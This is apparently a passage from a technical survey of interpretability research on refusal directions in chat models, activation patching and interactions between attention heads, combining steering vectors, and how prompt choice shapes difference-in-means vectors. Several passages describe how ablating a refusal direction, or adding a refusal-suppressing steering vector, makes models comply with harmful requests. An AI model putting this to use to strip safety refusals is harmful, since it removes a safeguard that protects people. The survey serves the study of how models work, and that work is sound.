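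In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single difference-in-means direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. Later researchers confirmed that such directions have strong effects but questioned whether there is only one.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that affect refusal. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found *cones* of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all combinations of several perpendicular vectors with weights of zero or more. The effect on refusal became weaker and less consistent as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

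A cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model computes one refusal score, the sum of an activation's two coordinates, and refuses if the score is above 3. For an activation of (2, 2), the score is 4. Removing either coordinate lowers it to 2 and stops the refusal, and adding to either coordinate raises it. Both perpendicular directions therefore control refusal, although the model uses only one score. If five coordinates contributed equally, removing one would lower the score by only a fifth, which would also explain why the effect weakens in larger cones.

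The evidence that different directions affect partly different prompts is harder to explain with a single score. In Gemma-2-2B, trying a few directions from a cone affected more prompts than the same number of random attempts with one direction. This advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew, so the directions may be only partly complementary.

Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions need not be independent. Removing either direction reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. Even a linear layer can cause this. If the layer adds the first coordinate to the second, removing the first coordinate from its input changes the second coordinate of its output.

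*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models: Concept Cones and Representational Independence* proposes representational independence as a stricter test than orthogonality. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. The paper reports several refusal directions that approximately meet this condition, though each additional one tended to have a weaker effect. It enforced and measured independence at the last token of harmful requests, so the same directions could still interact on other inputs.

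Directional ablation can also change behaviour not obviously related to refusal. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered scores by 3 to 8 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in all seven models compared. Either the direction represents something besides refusal, or removing it disrupts how the model answers ordinary questions.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

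Chat models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, such as an incomplete question or a task that needs a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed difference-in-means directions for 11 categories of refusal. These included several kinds of safety refusal, as well as refusals of requests that are beyond the model's abilities, treat the model as human, are ambiguous, or sound dangerous but are harmless.

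In Gemma-2-9B, directions computed from different samples of the same category were almost identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. Directions for different categories typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so the differences between categories are not just sampling noise. Safety refusals formed one group, and refusals due to missing abilities or information formed another. The directions for hate speech and assistance with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, while some pairs from different groups were nearly at right angles.

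A similarity of 0.5 may overstate what two categories have in common. For ten of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average activation on prompts from the same harmless pool. If two refusal averages and the harmless average differ from a common centre by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, the two difference vectors have a similarity of exactly 0.5, even though the refusals share only the comparison group. The similarity of 0.92 is too high to arise this way alone.

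Adding the directions gives better evidence for a shared component. At the strengths used in the main comparison, all 11 directions made Gemma and Llama refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Ten did so in Qwen, while the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed either rate. Most directions produced refusals on nearly every prompt at these strengths, which would hide any differences between them. At one intermediate strength in Gemma, the refusal rate on harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction, so the directions differ in potency. But they seem to follow much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced refusals on 100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for assistance with crimes gave almost the same result, 98% and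 66%, at half the strength.

The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. In Gemma, the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities led to answers about what an AI can't do, even when the request was harmful. The safety directions mostly led to answers about harm or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama and Qwen, where several non-safety directions also produced mostly safety language. A score that only counts refusals would not show these differences.

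Joad and colleagues then looked for the shared component among the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, whose activity increased most on refused prompts. At each of three layers, almost 900 features appeared on all 11 lists. Part of this overlap may be an artefact. Few features are active at any one time, so fewer than 1,000 may have become more active on refused prompts. Tied features would then fill the rest of each list, and a program that always breaks ties in the same order would pick many of the same ones each time.

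### What "one direction" can mean

Removing a direction had less uniform effects than adding one. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety prompts, most safety refusals disappeared in all three models, but many refusals of other kinds remained. Directions derived from a single category often transferred poorly to a mixed set of requests, and the degree of transfer varied greatly between models.

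Both the broad effects and the poor transfer are compatible with a shared component. Suppose refusals in one category add (1, 1, 0) to the activation and refusals in another add (1, 0, 1). The two directions share the first coordinate and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Removing the first category's direction from the second category's activation leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which keeps half of the shared coordinate and all of the coordinate specific to the second category. If the model refuses whenever the shared coordinate is above 0.7, the removal stops both kinds of refusal, but if the threshold is 0.3, the model still refuses in the second category. Removing one direction can therefore have the same effect on a similar category in one model and fail to in another, even when the directions are equally similar in both.

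"One direction" can mean that a single direction can change refusal on average over some set of requests, or that all refusals have the same representation. The evidence supports the first claim, at least for safety requests in the models tested, but the differences between categories contradict the second. Successfully removing refusal on safety requests is evidence for the first claim but little evidence for the second, because testing only one kind of refusal can't show whether the direction is shared or specific to that kind.

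The choice of test prompts also limits what the ablation results show. Joad and colleagues chose prompts that the unmodified Gemma refused, so its refusal rate started at 100% and could only fall. They used the same prompts for Llama and Qwen, which might have answered some of them without ablation. For those two models, the refusals that remain after ablation are therefore better evidence than the apparent drop in refusals.

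## When one component's effect depends on another

Most ablation and patching experiments change one component and let the rest of the model run normally, so they can miss a component that has a substitute. Suppose two switches are on, and either one is enough to keep a lamp lit. Turning off both puts the lamp out, but turning off only one leaves it lit, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

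The result of testing one switch at a time also depends on whether the switches start on or off. If either switch alone can light the lamp, the test finds both when they start off, because turning on either one lights the lamp. If the lamp needs both switches on, the test finds them only when they start on, because turning off either one puts the lamp out. Heimersheim and Nanda use this contrast to explain why it matters whether a researcher patches a wrong activation into a correct run or a correct activation into a wrong run.

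### Backup heads

GPT-2 small has substitutes of this kind. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it picks the unrepeated name in the indirect-object task. The model gives that name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of their sentences, and the average difference across all sentences is 3.56. They identified 26 attention heads that account for most of this behavior. Some detect which name is repeated, *S-Inhibition* heads reduce attention to that name, and three *Name Mover* heads copy the remaining name to the output.

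"Interpretability in the Wild" knocked out all three Name Movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The paper calls the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout *Backup Name Movers*.

They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. However, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes attention layers compensating for one another during factual recall in models trained without dropout. The compensation is usually partial, and in that work it made up for about 70% of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for single heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found incomplete compensation for many heads in later layers. A single ablation is therefore more likely to understate such a head's importance than to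 miss it entirely.

These interactions can be difficult to find by random search. The 26 heads alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. To check whether the circuit was missing anything, Wang and colleagues removed the same subset of its heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compared the logit differences. There are 67 million possible subsets, so they tested only a sample. When they removed random subsets, or whole groups of heads that share a role, the circuit and the full model had similar logit differences. But a search that chose heads one by one to widen the gap found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

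### Four runs of the model

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how far a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. They take a *clean* prompt and a *corrupted* version of it, for example with three unrelated names in place of the originals. The component's output can come from either prompt, and the rest of the model can run on either prompt, which gives four runs. Write Y(rest, component) for the logit difference in each:

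- Y(clean, clean), the ordinary run on the clean prompt
- Y(clean, corrupted), the clean prompt with the component's output from the corrupted one
- Y(corrupted, clean), the corrupted prompt with the component's output from the clean one
- Y(corrupted, corrupted), the ordinary run on the corrupted prompt.

Three quantities follow:

patching effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

pure effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

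interaction = patching effect − pure effect.

Most studies report only the patching effect, which is the sum of the pure effect and the interaction. The table gives all three quantities for one switch of a hypothetical lamp, where "clean" means on, and for two attention heads in GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 values are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs.

| Component | Patching effect | Pure effect | Interaction |
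|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, either one is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Switch, both are needed | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Switch, each adds one unit of light | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head 9 in layer 9, a Name Mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| Head 5 in layer 5, which helps detect the repeated name | 1.08 | 0.02 | +1.06 |

The Name Mover has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads but ranks only 12th by patching effect. The head in layer 5 ranks 2nd by patching effect and 19th by pure effect. Its pure effect is small because a signal about which name to copy can't bring back the right name when the corrupted prompt doesn't contain it.

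Each measure gives the head's effect in only one setting of the rest of the model, so neither is the head's true importance. The effects also differ between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Why similar prompts hide interactions

The interaction is the change in a component's effect when the rest of the model changes, so it depends on curvature, as the effect of a steering vector does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

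|interaction| ≤ D_component × D_rest × K.

D_component is how far changing the prompt moves the component's output, and D_rest is how far it moves everything else in the residual stream at that point. K is the largest second derivative of the model's output, in any direction, over the region between the four runs. If the later layers are linear in that region, K and the interaction are both zero.

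Suppose the output is the component's value times the value of the rest of the model. Changing the prompt raises the component's value by 2 and the rest's from 4 to 7. The pure effect is 2 × 4 = 8, the patching effect is 2 × 7 = 14, and the interaction is the difference, 6. If the corrupted prompt is half as far away, the component's value rises by 1 and the rest's from 4 to 5.5. The pure effect halves to 4, but the interaction falls to a quarter, 1.5. The two measures therefore agree more closely when the prompts are similar.

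Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by each measure and correlated the rankings.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular to plural or back | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Indirect objects | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
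| Indirect objects | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

The value of 0.15 probably overstates the disagreement about the heads that matter, because it covers every head in the model. Most heads have effects near zero, and their order is largely noise. GPT-2 medium also has 384 heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. But in GPT-2 small the disagreement clearly extends to the most important heads, since the Name Mover falls from 1st to 12th.

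A high correlation isn't reassuring by itself, because two similar prompts may not differ in what a component responds to. When the experimenters only swap the names, the corrupted sentence still has a repeated name. All four heads in one group that helps detect the repetition, including the head in layer 5, then rank outside the top 26 by patching effect.

Tests on artificial models can also miss interactions. Researchers often check patching methods on transformers that a compiler called Tracr builds from short programs, because the correct circuit is known. Tracr stores each variable in its own perpendicular part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only its input variables, so effects mostly add. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked, every interaction was below 0.00001, so success on these programs is little evidence that a method can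 handle interactions.

### Patching groups of components

Components can also interact with one another when a researcher patches several at once. For two components patched in a clean run,

fall from patching both = fall from A + fall from B + interaction between A and B.

These are drops in the output, so the interaction has the opposite sign from the one in the earlier table, and a positive value means that the components can partly replace each other. In one task, GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the second MLP layer alone lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the third alone lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, so the interaction is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216.

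With more components, every subset of two or more has its own interaction term, which makes about 67 million terms for the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore treated the circuit as one component and the other 118 heads as another. Patching the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other heads lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, less than patching the circuit alone, so the interaction is −2.52. The other heads push the model towards the right name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name when the circuit is patched.

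They also re-examined the eight backup heads. Four behave much like Name Movers, and all four have the negative interaction with the rest of the model that a backup should have. But for three of those four, ablating the Name Movers changed the head's effect by at most 0.02. Among the other backup heads, one increased its contribution from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. A component's interaction with the rest of the model therefore doesn't reliably indicate which particular components it can replace.

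### Interactions that single patches cannot detect

Researchers sometimes try to infer how two attention heads work together by patching one head at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves that this can be impossible, no matter how many single-head patches researchers run.

Suppose head A feeds head B. Summarise their outputs by the numbers a and b, both 0 on the clean prompt, and suppose B simply copies A, so that b = a. Patching A moves a, and B then recomputes, so every such run has b = a. Patching B leaves A alone, so every such run has a = 0. Now compare two theories of the output:

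Y = a + b and Y = a + b + 5a(b − a).

The extra term is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a, so the theories make the same prediction for any patch to a single output. Their predictions can differ when the experimenter sets both outputs. With a = 1 and b = 2, the first theory predicts 3 and the second predicts 8.

The number of undetectable terms grows quickly with the number of components. If outputs depend on one another linearly and theories may include terms up to degree three, single patches leave 3 of 10 independent terms undetermined for two components and 40 of 56 for five. Fewer terms are undetectable when the dependence is nonlinear. If B depends on A through normalisation, only terms of degree five or more can be undetectable, and if it depends on A through a softmax, no polynomial term can be. These results assume unlimited, noiseless data.

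In real models, patching one layer at a time gave weak evidence about how the layers interact. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs with pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, reducing each layer's output to one number. Single patches could in principle detect every term up to degree three. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction that the connection between the layers tends to hide was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when the researchers patched both layers at once. This measures how easily the experiment would detect the interaction, not whether it exists. The researchers chose the analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs share prompts.

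The comparison between single and joint patching depended heavily on the range of the patches. At first, the single patches extended beyond the values that the other prompts produced, while the joint patches did not. Joint patching appeared worse than single patching at detecting at least one kind of term in 105 of the 185 runs. When both used the same range, this happened in only 9 runs.

### The four-point test

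Single patches give the effect of B while A is clean. To find out whether that effect stays the same after A changes, Kadu and colleagues add two runs. Let u and v be replacement outputs for A and B, and let 0 stand for the clean output. The test computes

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)].

The first bracket is B's effect after A changes, and the second is B's effect before. If T is zero, the two effects are equal. With u = 1 and v = 2, T is 0 in the first invented theory and 10 in the second.

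They applied the test to S-Inhibition heads (A) and Name Movers (B) in GPT-2 small, using 256 combinations of replacement outputs in each of 31 runs. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head's output shifted the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its usual size, measured as a root mean square over the combinations. The largest shift within a run was typically 17.4%. In a replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria set in advance, the shifts were again small for all eight sentence templates.

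A small T is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for the same heads, because the experiments measure different things. S-Inhibition heads work mainly by changing which name the Name Movers attend to, and the four-point test excludes this effect by fixing the Name Mover's output. Suppose the output is Y = a + b, where b is normally the product of a and another signal n. T is then zero because the last step is a sum, even though a and n would interact strongly in ordinary runs. The 2.62% therefore describes only how the later layers combine the two heads' outputs.

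A cubic formula fitted to the single patches predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, while assuming that T is zero gave an error of 0.010. Additivity was nearly right in this case, but the researchers needed the joint runs to find that out. The same circuit behaved very differently in the group knockouts, so we can't assume either that interactions are large or that they are negligible. The test needs only two extra runs for each combination of outputs, which is little extra computation when an argument depends on a pair of heads.

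### Several steering vectors at once

People who steer models often want more than one change, such as an answer that is both cautious and brief. Two steering vectors can interfere with each other even if their effects add perfectly. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, and each trait's score is the activation's component along that trait's vector. Adding both vectors then raises each score by 1 + c instead of 1.

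*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these similarities for five conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a similarity of −0.45, so in this simple picture adding both would raise each score by only 0.55. "Casual" and "empathetic" had a similarity of 0.46, so adding both would raise each score by 1.46. In a separate set of personality traits, the longest vector at one layer was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it would dominate any plain sum.

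A researcher can correct for the overlap by rescaling the sum until each score rises by exactly 1. The total shift then has length √(2/(1 + c)), which is 1.17 for the casual and empathetic pair, 1.41 for perpendicular vectors and 1.91 for the concise and expert pair. Four perpendicular vectors need a shift of length 2. Since strong steering damages text, each extra trait limits how strongly the others can be steered, and opposed traits impose the tightest limit.

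*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a stricter result under its own assumptions. If the two trait directions have a negative dot product, no strength of the second vector achieves both traits. However, the theorem holds the strength of the first vector fixed. In the simple picture above, raising both strengths achieves both traits but requires a longer shift.

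Perpendicular vectors can also interact in the strict sense. If the output is the product of the activation's two coordinates and both start at zero, adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone changes nothing, but adding both raises the output by 1. Normalisation causes a milder interaction. For example, if an activation of length 10 and two steering vectors of length 5 are all at right angles, adding the first vector and rescaling the result to length 1 gives a component of 0.45 along that vector. Adding both vectors before rescaling reduces that component to 0.41.

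### When combined vectors work

Some pairs of steering vectors keep almost their full effects when added together. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards "inventive" alone gave a trait score of 88.4, and steering towards "nervous" alone gave 45.6. Steering with the sum of the two vectors, which are nearly perpendicular, gave 87.9 for "inventive" and 44.8 for "nervous".

The effect of combining steering vectors seems to depend on where they are added to the model. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) tested vectors for several behaviours, first merged into one and then added separately at different places in the model. The merged vector substantially shifted only myopia (a preference for short-term rewards) in the intended direction. The separate vectors reliably steered both myopia and wealth-seeking, but affected two other behaviours only slightly.

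Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, followed the same approach in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They added a vector for the answer's language at an early layer and a vector for a behaviour at a middle layer. In all four models, combining the language vector with one that suppresses refusal worked better on average than asking for both in the prompt. Combining it with a vector for conciseness generally worked worse than prompting.

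Kang and colleagues suggest that the language and conciseness vectors interfere because they are less consistently perpendicular. The evidence for this is thin, because all the similarities were close to zero and the slight overlap appeared at late layers, whereas in the smallest model they added the vectors earlier, at layers 6 and 14 of 32. The comparison with prompting also favours the refusal vector, because models readily follow a request to be brief but often ignore a request not to refuse.

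Subbiah and colleagues had less success with writing preferences. They combined pairs of vectors in several ways and compared each trait's score, out of 100, with its score under a single vector.

| How they combined two vectors | Qwen, fall in trait score | Qwen, coherence | Llama, fall in trait score | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each at its own layer | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
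| Overlap removed, then added | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal lengths, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal lengths, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

The second and third methods reduce to the first when the two vectors were tuned for different layers.

When each vector keeps its own layer and strength, a fall in the trait score is a real interaction, but it may come mostly from damage to the text, since nonsense scores low on most traits. Subbiah and colleagues required a coherence of only 75 when tuning a single vector, so adding a second at full strength could easily push the text below that limit. Averaging the vectors instead divides the strength among them, so each trait would weaken even if the effects added perfectly.

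With four vectors, most methods produced no trait expression or a negative score on summaries and emails. The equal-length averages became more coherent as more vectors were added, as one would expect if each vector was just getting weaker.

Ghasemi and colleagues found the same decline and tried to prevent it. Their method, ORBIT, rotates each activation once within the space spanned by all the trait directions, instead of adding vectors. They scored methods by a gain that is positive only if every trait improves. For the conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B, plain addition scored 2.52 with one trait, 0.44 with two and −0.13 with three. ORBIT scored higher, at 2.76, 0.81 and 0.02, but declined almost as steeply. Its advantage was larger on the personality traits, where it scored 0.99 with three traits, compared with 0.11 for plain addition.

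Part of ORBIT's advantage may come from acting at every layer, while plain addition acts at only a few. Some of the decline may also come from the scoring. The unsteered model's average tone score rose from 3.8 to 5.2 out of 10 as the number of target traits increased, although the model was unchanged. This higher baseline left less room for improvement.

Training can replace some of the manual tuning. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) trains a gate for each trait and then trains the gates jointly for every combination, because earlier results depended strongly on the choice of layers and strengths. Joint training gives up the main convenience of steering vectors, which is that a researcher can compute them separately and add them as needed.

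*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) calls a pair of trait vectors constructive if both traits stay strong, dominant if one suppresses the other, and destructive if both weaken. These labels would be more informative for single prompts than for averages. For example, the average scores for "inventive" and "nervous" barely change when the two are combined, but the interaction could still be +10 on half of the prompts and −10 on the other half. Running each prompt four times, with neither vector, with each one alone, and with both together, would measure the interaction directly.

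## How the choice of prompts changes the result

A difference-in-means vector depends on the prompts used to find it, and so does any list of components that matter for a task. Two researchers who study the same behaviour in the same model can therefore get different results. One possible reason is *sampling error*, where they used too few prompts for chance differences to average out. Using more prompts reduces this error. The other is *sampling bias*, where they drew prompts from the wrong population, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't help. For example, they may have used only multiple-choice questions when they care about all questions.

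### Sampling error and sampling bias

Suppose a researcher averages the activation differences of N prompt pairs, and let v be the average over all pairs of that kind that could exist. The typical distance between the researcher's vector and v is

standard error = √(tr(Σ)/N).

Σ is the covariance matrix of the pairwise differences, and its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all their coordinates. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random error is nearly perpendicular to v, so the cosine similarity between the researcher's vector and v is about

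‖v‖ / √(‖v‖² + tr(Σ)/N).

Suppose the average difference in two coordinates is (3, 4) for multiple-choice questions and (3, −4) for open-ended ones. Thousands of other coordinates vary randomly around zero, with a total variance of 400. A researcher wants a vector for an equal mix of the two formats, which has an average of (3, 0), but samples only multiple-choice questions.

| Pairs | Similarity to the multiple-choice average | Similarity to the average for the mix |
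|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.60 |

With 400 pairs, the sampling error has nearly disappeared, but the vector is still far from the one the researcher wants. Splitting the dataset in two and comparing the vectors from each half wouldn't reveal the problem, because their similarity would be about 0.93.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied directions that separate examples of a concept from random examples. They kept the concept examples fixed and proved that, for several methods including the difference in means, the variance of such a direction falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this on images, tables and text. If each group has a total variance of 400, then 50 examples in each give a squared error of 8 + 8 =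 16. Increasing the random examples to 1,000 lowers this only to 8.4, because the concept examples still contribute 8.

A score that counts signs can remain unstable after the concept's direction has stabilized. Wenkmann and Garreau also computed the share of inputs on which moving along this direction raises the model's score for a class. The variance of this share often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to inputs whose slope is at or near zero, where a tiny change in the direction can flip the slope's sign. The share of anti-steerable inputs also depends on counting signs, so it could differ between two almost identical vectors.

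Sampling error also makes vectors longer. In the example, the expected squared length is 25 + 400/N, so a vector from 16 pairs has a length of about 7.1 and one from 400 pairs about 5.1. This may explain a result in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), where steering improved with more examples even though the difference between the two groups' activations shrank. For a "vegan" persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving at higher strengths before the text broke down. If the extra length is noise, a small-sample vector adds about as much of the intended direction as a large-sample vector at the same strength, but also adds more unrelated disturbance.

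### How many pairs a steering vector needs

Braun measured how quickly real steering vectors converge as the number of pairs grows. For each of the 36 two-option datasets, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. In most datasets, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

These figures are slightly too high because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the vectors share some random error. By the formula above, a similarity of 0.90 at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87 with the true average, and 0.95 at 150 pairs to about 0.93.

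Steering vectors converged with fewer pairs in datasets that were easier to steer. In the most steerable datasets, a single pair's difference was typically about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If the difference is twice as long, tr(Σ) is about 3 times ‖v‖², and the formula gives a similarity of 0.95 at 28 pairs. If it is four times as long, tr(Σ) is about 15 times ‖v‖², and reaching the same similarity takes 139 pairs.

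Too few prompts can't be the main reason that steering fails on individual questions. Braun's steering experiments used 250 prompt pairs, enough for a stable vector in most datasets, but steering still shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions.

### Seven kinds of prompt for the same behaviour

Braun also varied the type of prompt while keeping the behaviour the same. The seven types included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, the final answer, or any combination of these. Braun took the activation at the answer token if the prompt included the answer, and otherwise at the last token before the model would answer.

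The seven types gave different vectors for the same dataset, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet all seven moved the average logit difference in the intended direction, and no type was clearly best. Depending on the type, the logit difference moved the wrong way on 29% to 43% of test questions. Datasets that were easy to steer with one type of vector also tended to be easy to steer with the others, with many correlations above 0.8. Part of this agreement may arise because every vector was tested on the same questions.

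More data would not make these vectors converge on one another, because each type of prompt has its own average. Vectors from prompts with an instruction and no final answer settled fastest. With only 10 pairs, they were within 0.95 of their reference in most datasets, but they didn't steer better. A shared instruction probably adds much the same shift to every pair, and averaging preserves whatever the pairs have in common, even if it is unrelated to the behaviour.

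The seven vectors differ in ways that affect the model's output. If they all contained the concept's true direction plus parts that had no effect, they should work well and badly on the same questions. But the correlations between vectors were much weaker for individual questions than for datasets, and the vector from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others.

Braun interprets each vector as a different linear approximation of a behaviour that the model represents nonlinearly. On this evidence, it would be wrong to call any one of them *the* direction for the behaviour. A more accurate description would name the prompts and the token position, for example "the average difference at the answer letter on these two-option questions". However, the comparison covers only one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and all the test questions had the same format as the prompts that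 contain only a question and its answer, which may favour vectors computed from those prompts.

### One direction that seemed to encode several concepts

Researchers met the same problem earlier when they tried to interpret directions without steering. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a Wikipedia dataset were about historical events and began with dates, and those from novels were about characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

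Annotators found a shared pattern in the ten sentences that most activated a neuron for 80% of the neurons they examined, compared with 14% of random sets of ten sentences. The average neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a coherent list of top sentences is weak evidence that a direction has a special role in the model.

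Bolukbasi and colleagues offer two main explanations. The datasets occupy different regions of activation space, so the points farthest along a direction are in different places for each dataset. Sentences with nearby activations also tend to have similar meanings, so the sentences farthest along a direction in one dataset often share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it.

In "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT", Bolukbasi et al. distinguish *global* concepts, which become more common along a direction in all data, from *dataset-level* concepts, which do so only within the region one dataset occupies. *Local* concepts form clusters and have no direction. To look for the first two, they sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted the words in each group. In any single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups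 for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. Only 1.6% of pairs had the same trend in all four datasets. That is far more than the roughly 0.06% we would expect if the trends in the datasets were unrelated, so global directions do exist in BERT, but they are a small minority.

The direction computed for a concept from labelled examples can also depend on the dataset. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues that directions for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they are computed from different example sets.

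### Which activations to average

Even after choosing a behaviour, a researcher must choose which text to run through the model and which tokens to read activations from. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only these two choices in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, using many emojis or refusing. For the emoji target, the text could be an instruction to use emojis followed by a question, the same text with an emoji-filled answer added, or the answer alone. They read activations from the last token or averaged them over all tokens. An answer counted as a success if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable.

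| Text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48% | 33% |
| Prompt and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

Ye and colleagues argue that the useful signal for a steering vector occurs just before the model starts or continues a behaviour. Text that already contains the behaviour is therefore not the best source of a vector for producing it. At the last token of a finished answer, the model has nothing left to produce, but an average over the whole answer includes many points where it is about to continue the behaviour, for instance by adding another emoji.

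The test of this idea on simple relations, such as antonyms, doesn't fully isolate the effect of timing. Reading the model just before it answered worked far better than averaging over text that included the answer. But the prompts without the answer also contained an instruction, solved examples or both, while the text with the answer was a bare pair such as "big" and "small". Reading the same prompt one token before and one token after the answer would be a fairer comparison.

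These large differences seem to conflict with Braun's finding that prompt types perform about equally well, but several differences between the experiments could explain this. Braun always subtracted a matching negative prompt and measured the score of an answer letter, while Ye and colleagues generated free text and included methods that subtract nothing. Ye and colleagues also searched for the best layer and strength for each vector, so their percentages reflect what a vector can achieve under favourable conditions. The ranking also varied by model. In Qwen, the average over prompt and answer did slightly better than the last token of the prompt (53% to 51%).

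The comparison prompts matter as much as the prompts that show the behaviour. Ye and colleagues built prompts that stopped just before the target. One ended with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", and its earlier turns made "dog" the likely next word. They then took the activation on the same final question and unfinished answer without the earlier turns, and subtracted it from the activation on the full prompt. The table shows success rates for vectors made by simple averaging.

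| Model | Nothing subtracted | Ordinary negative prompts subtracted | Matched prompts subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 29% | 60% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 35% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 58% | 73% |

Every prompt contains a question and the start of an answer, and both contribute to the average. A researcher can remove their contribution only by subtracting prompts that also contain them, so averaging more prompts would not have produced this gain.

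### Vectors from a single example

Researchers can also optimise a steering vector by gradient descent, and one example can be enough. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) tried this on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, to stop it from describing objects that aren't there.

Without optimisation, the evidence that a single image is enough was weak. Vectors computed separately for every image lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 53.0% to 47.8%. Vectors computed from one random image and applied to 500 others lowered it to 51.4% on average, but the reported spread of 3.1 points is about twice that 1.6-point improvement.

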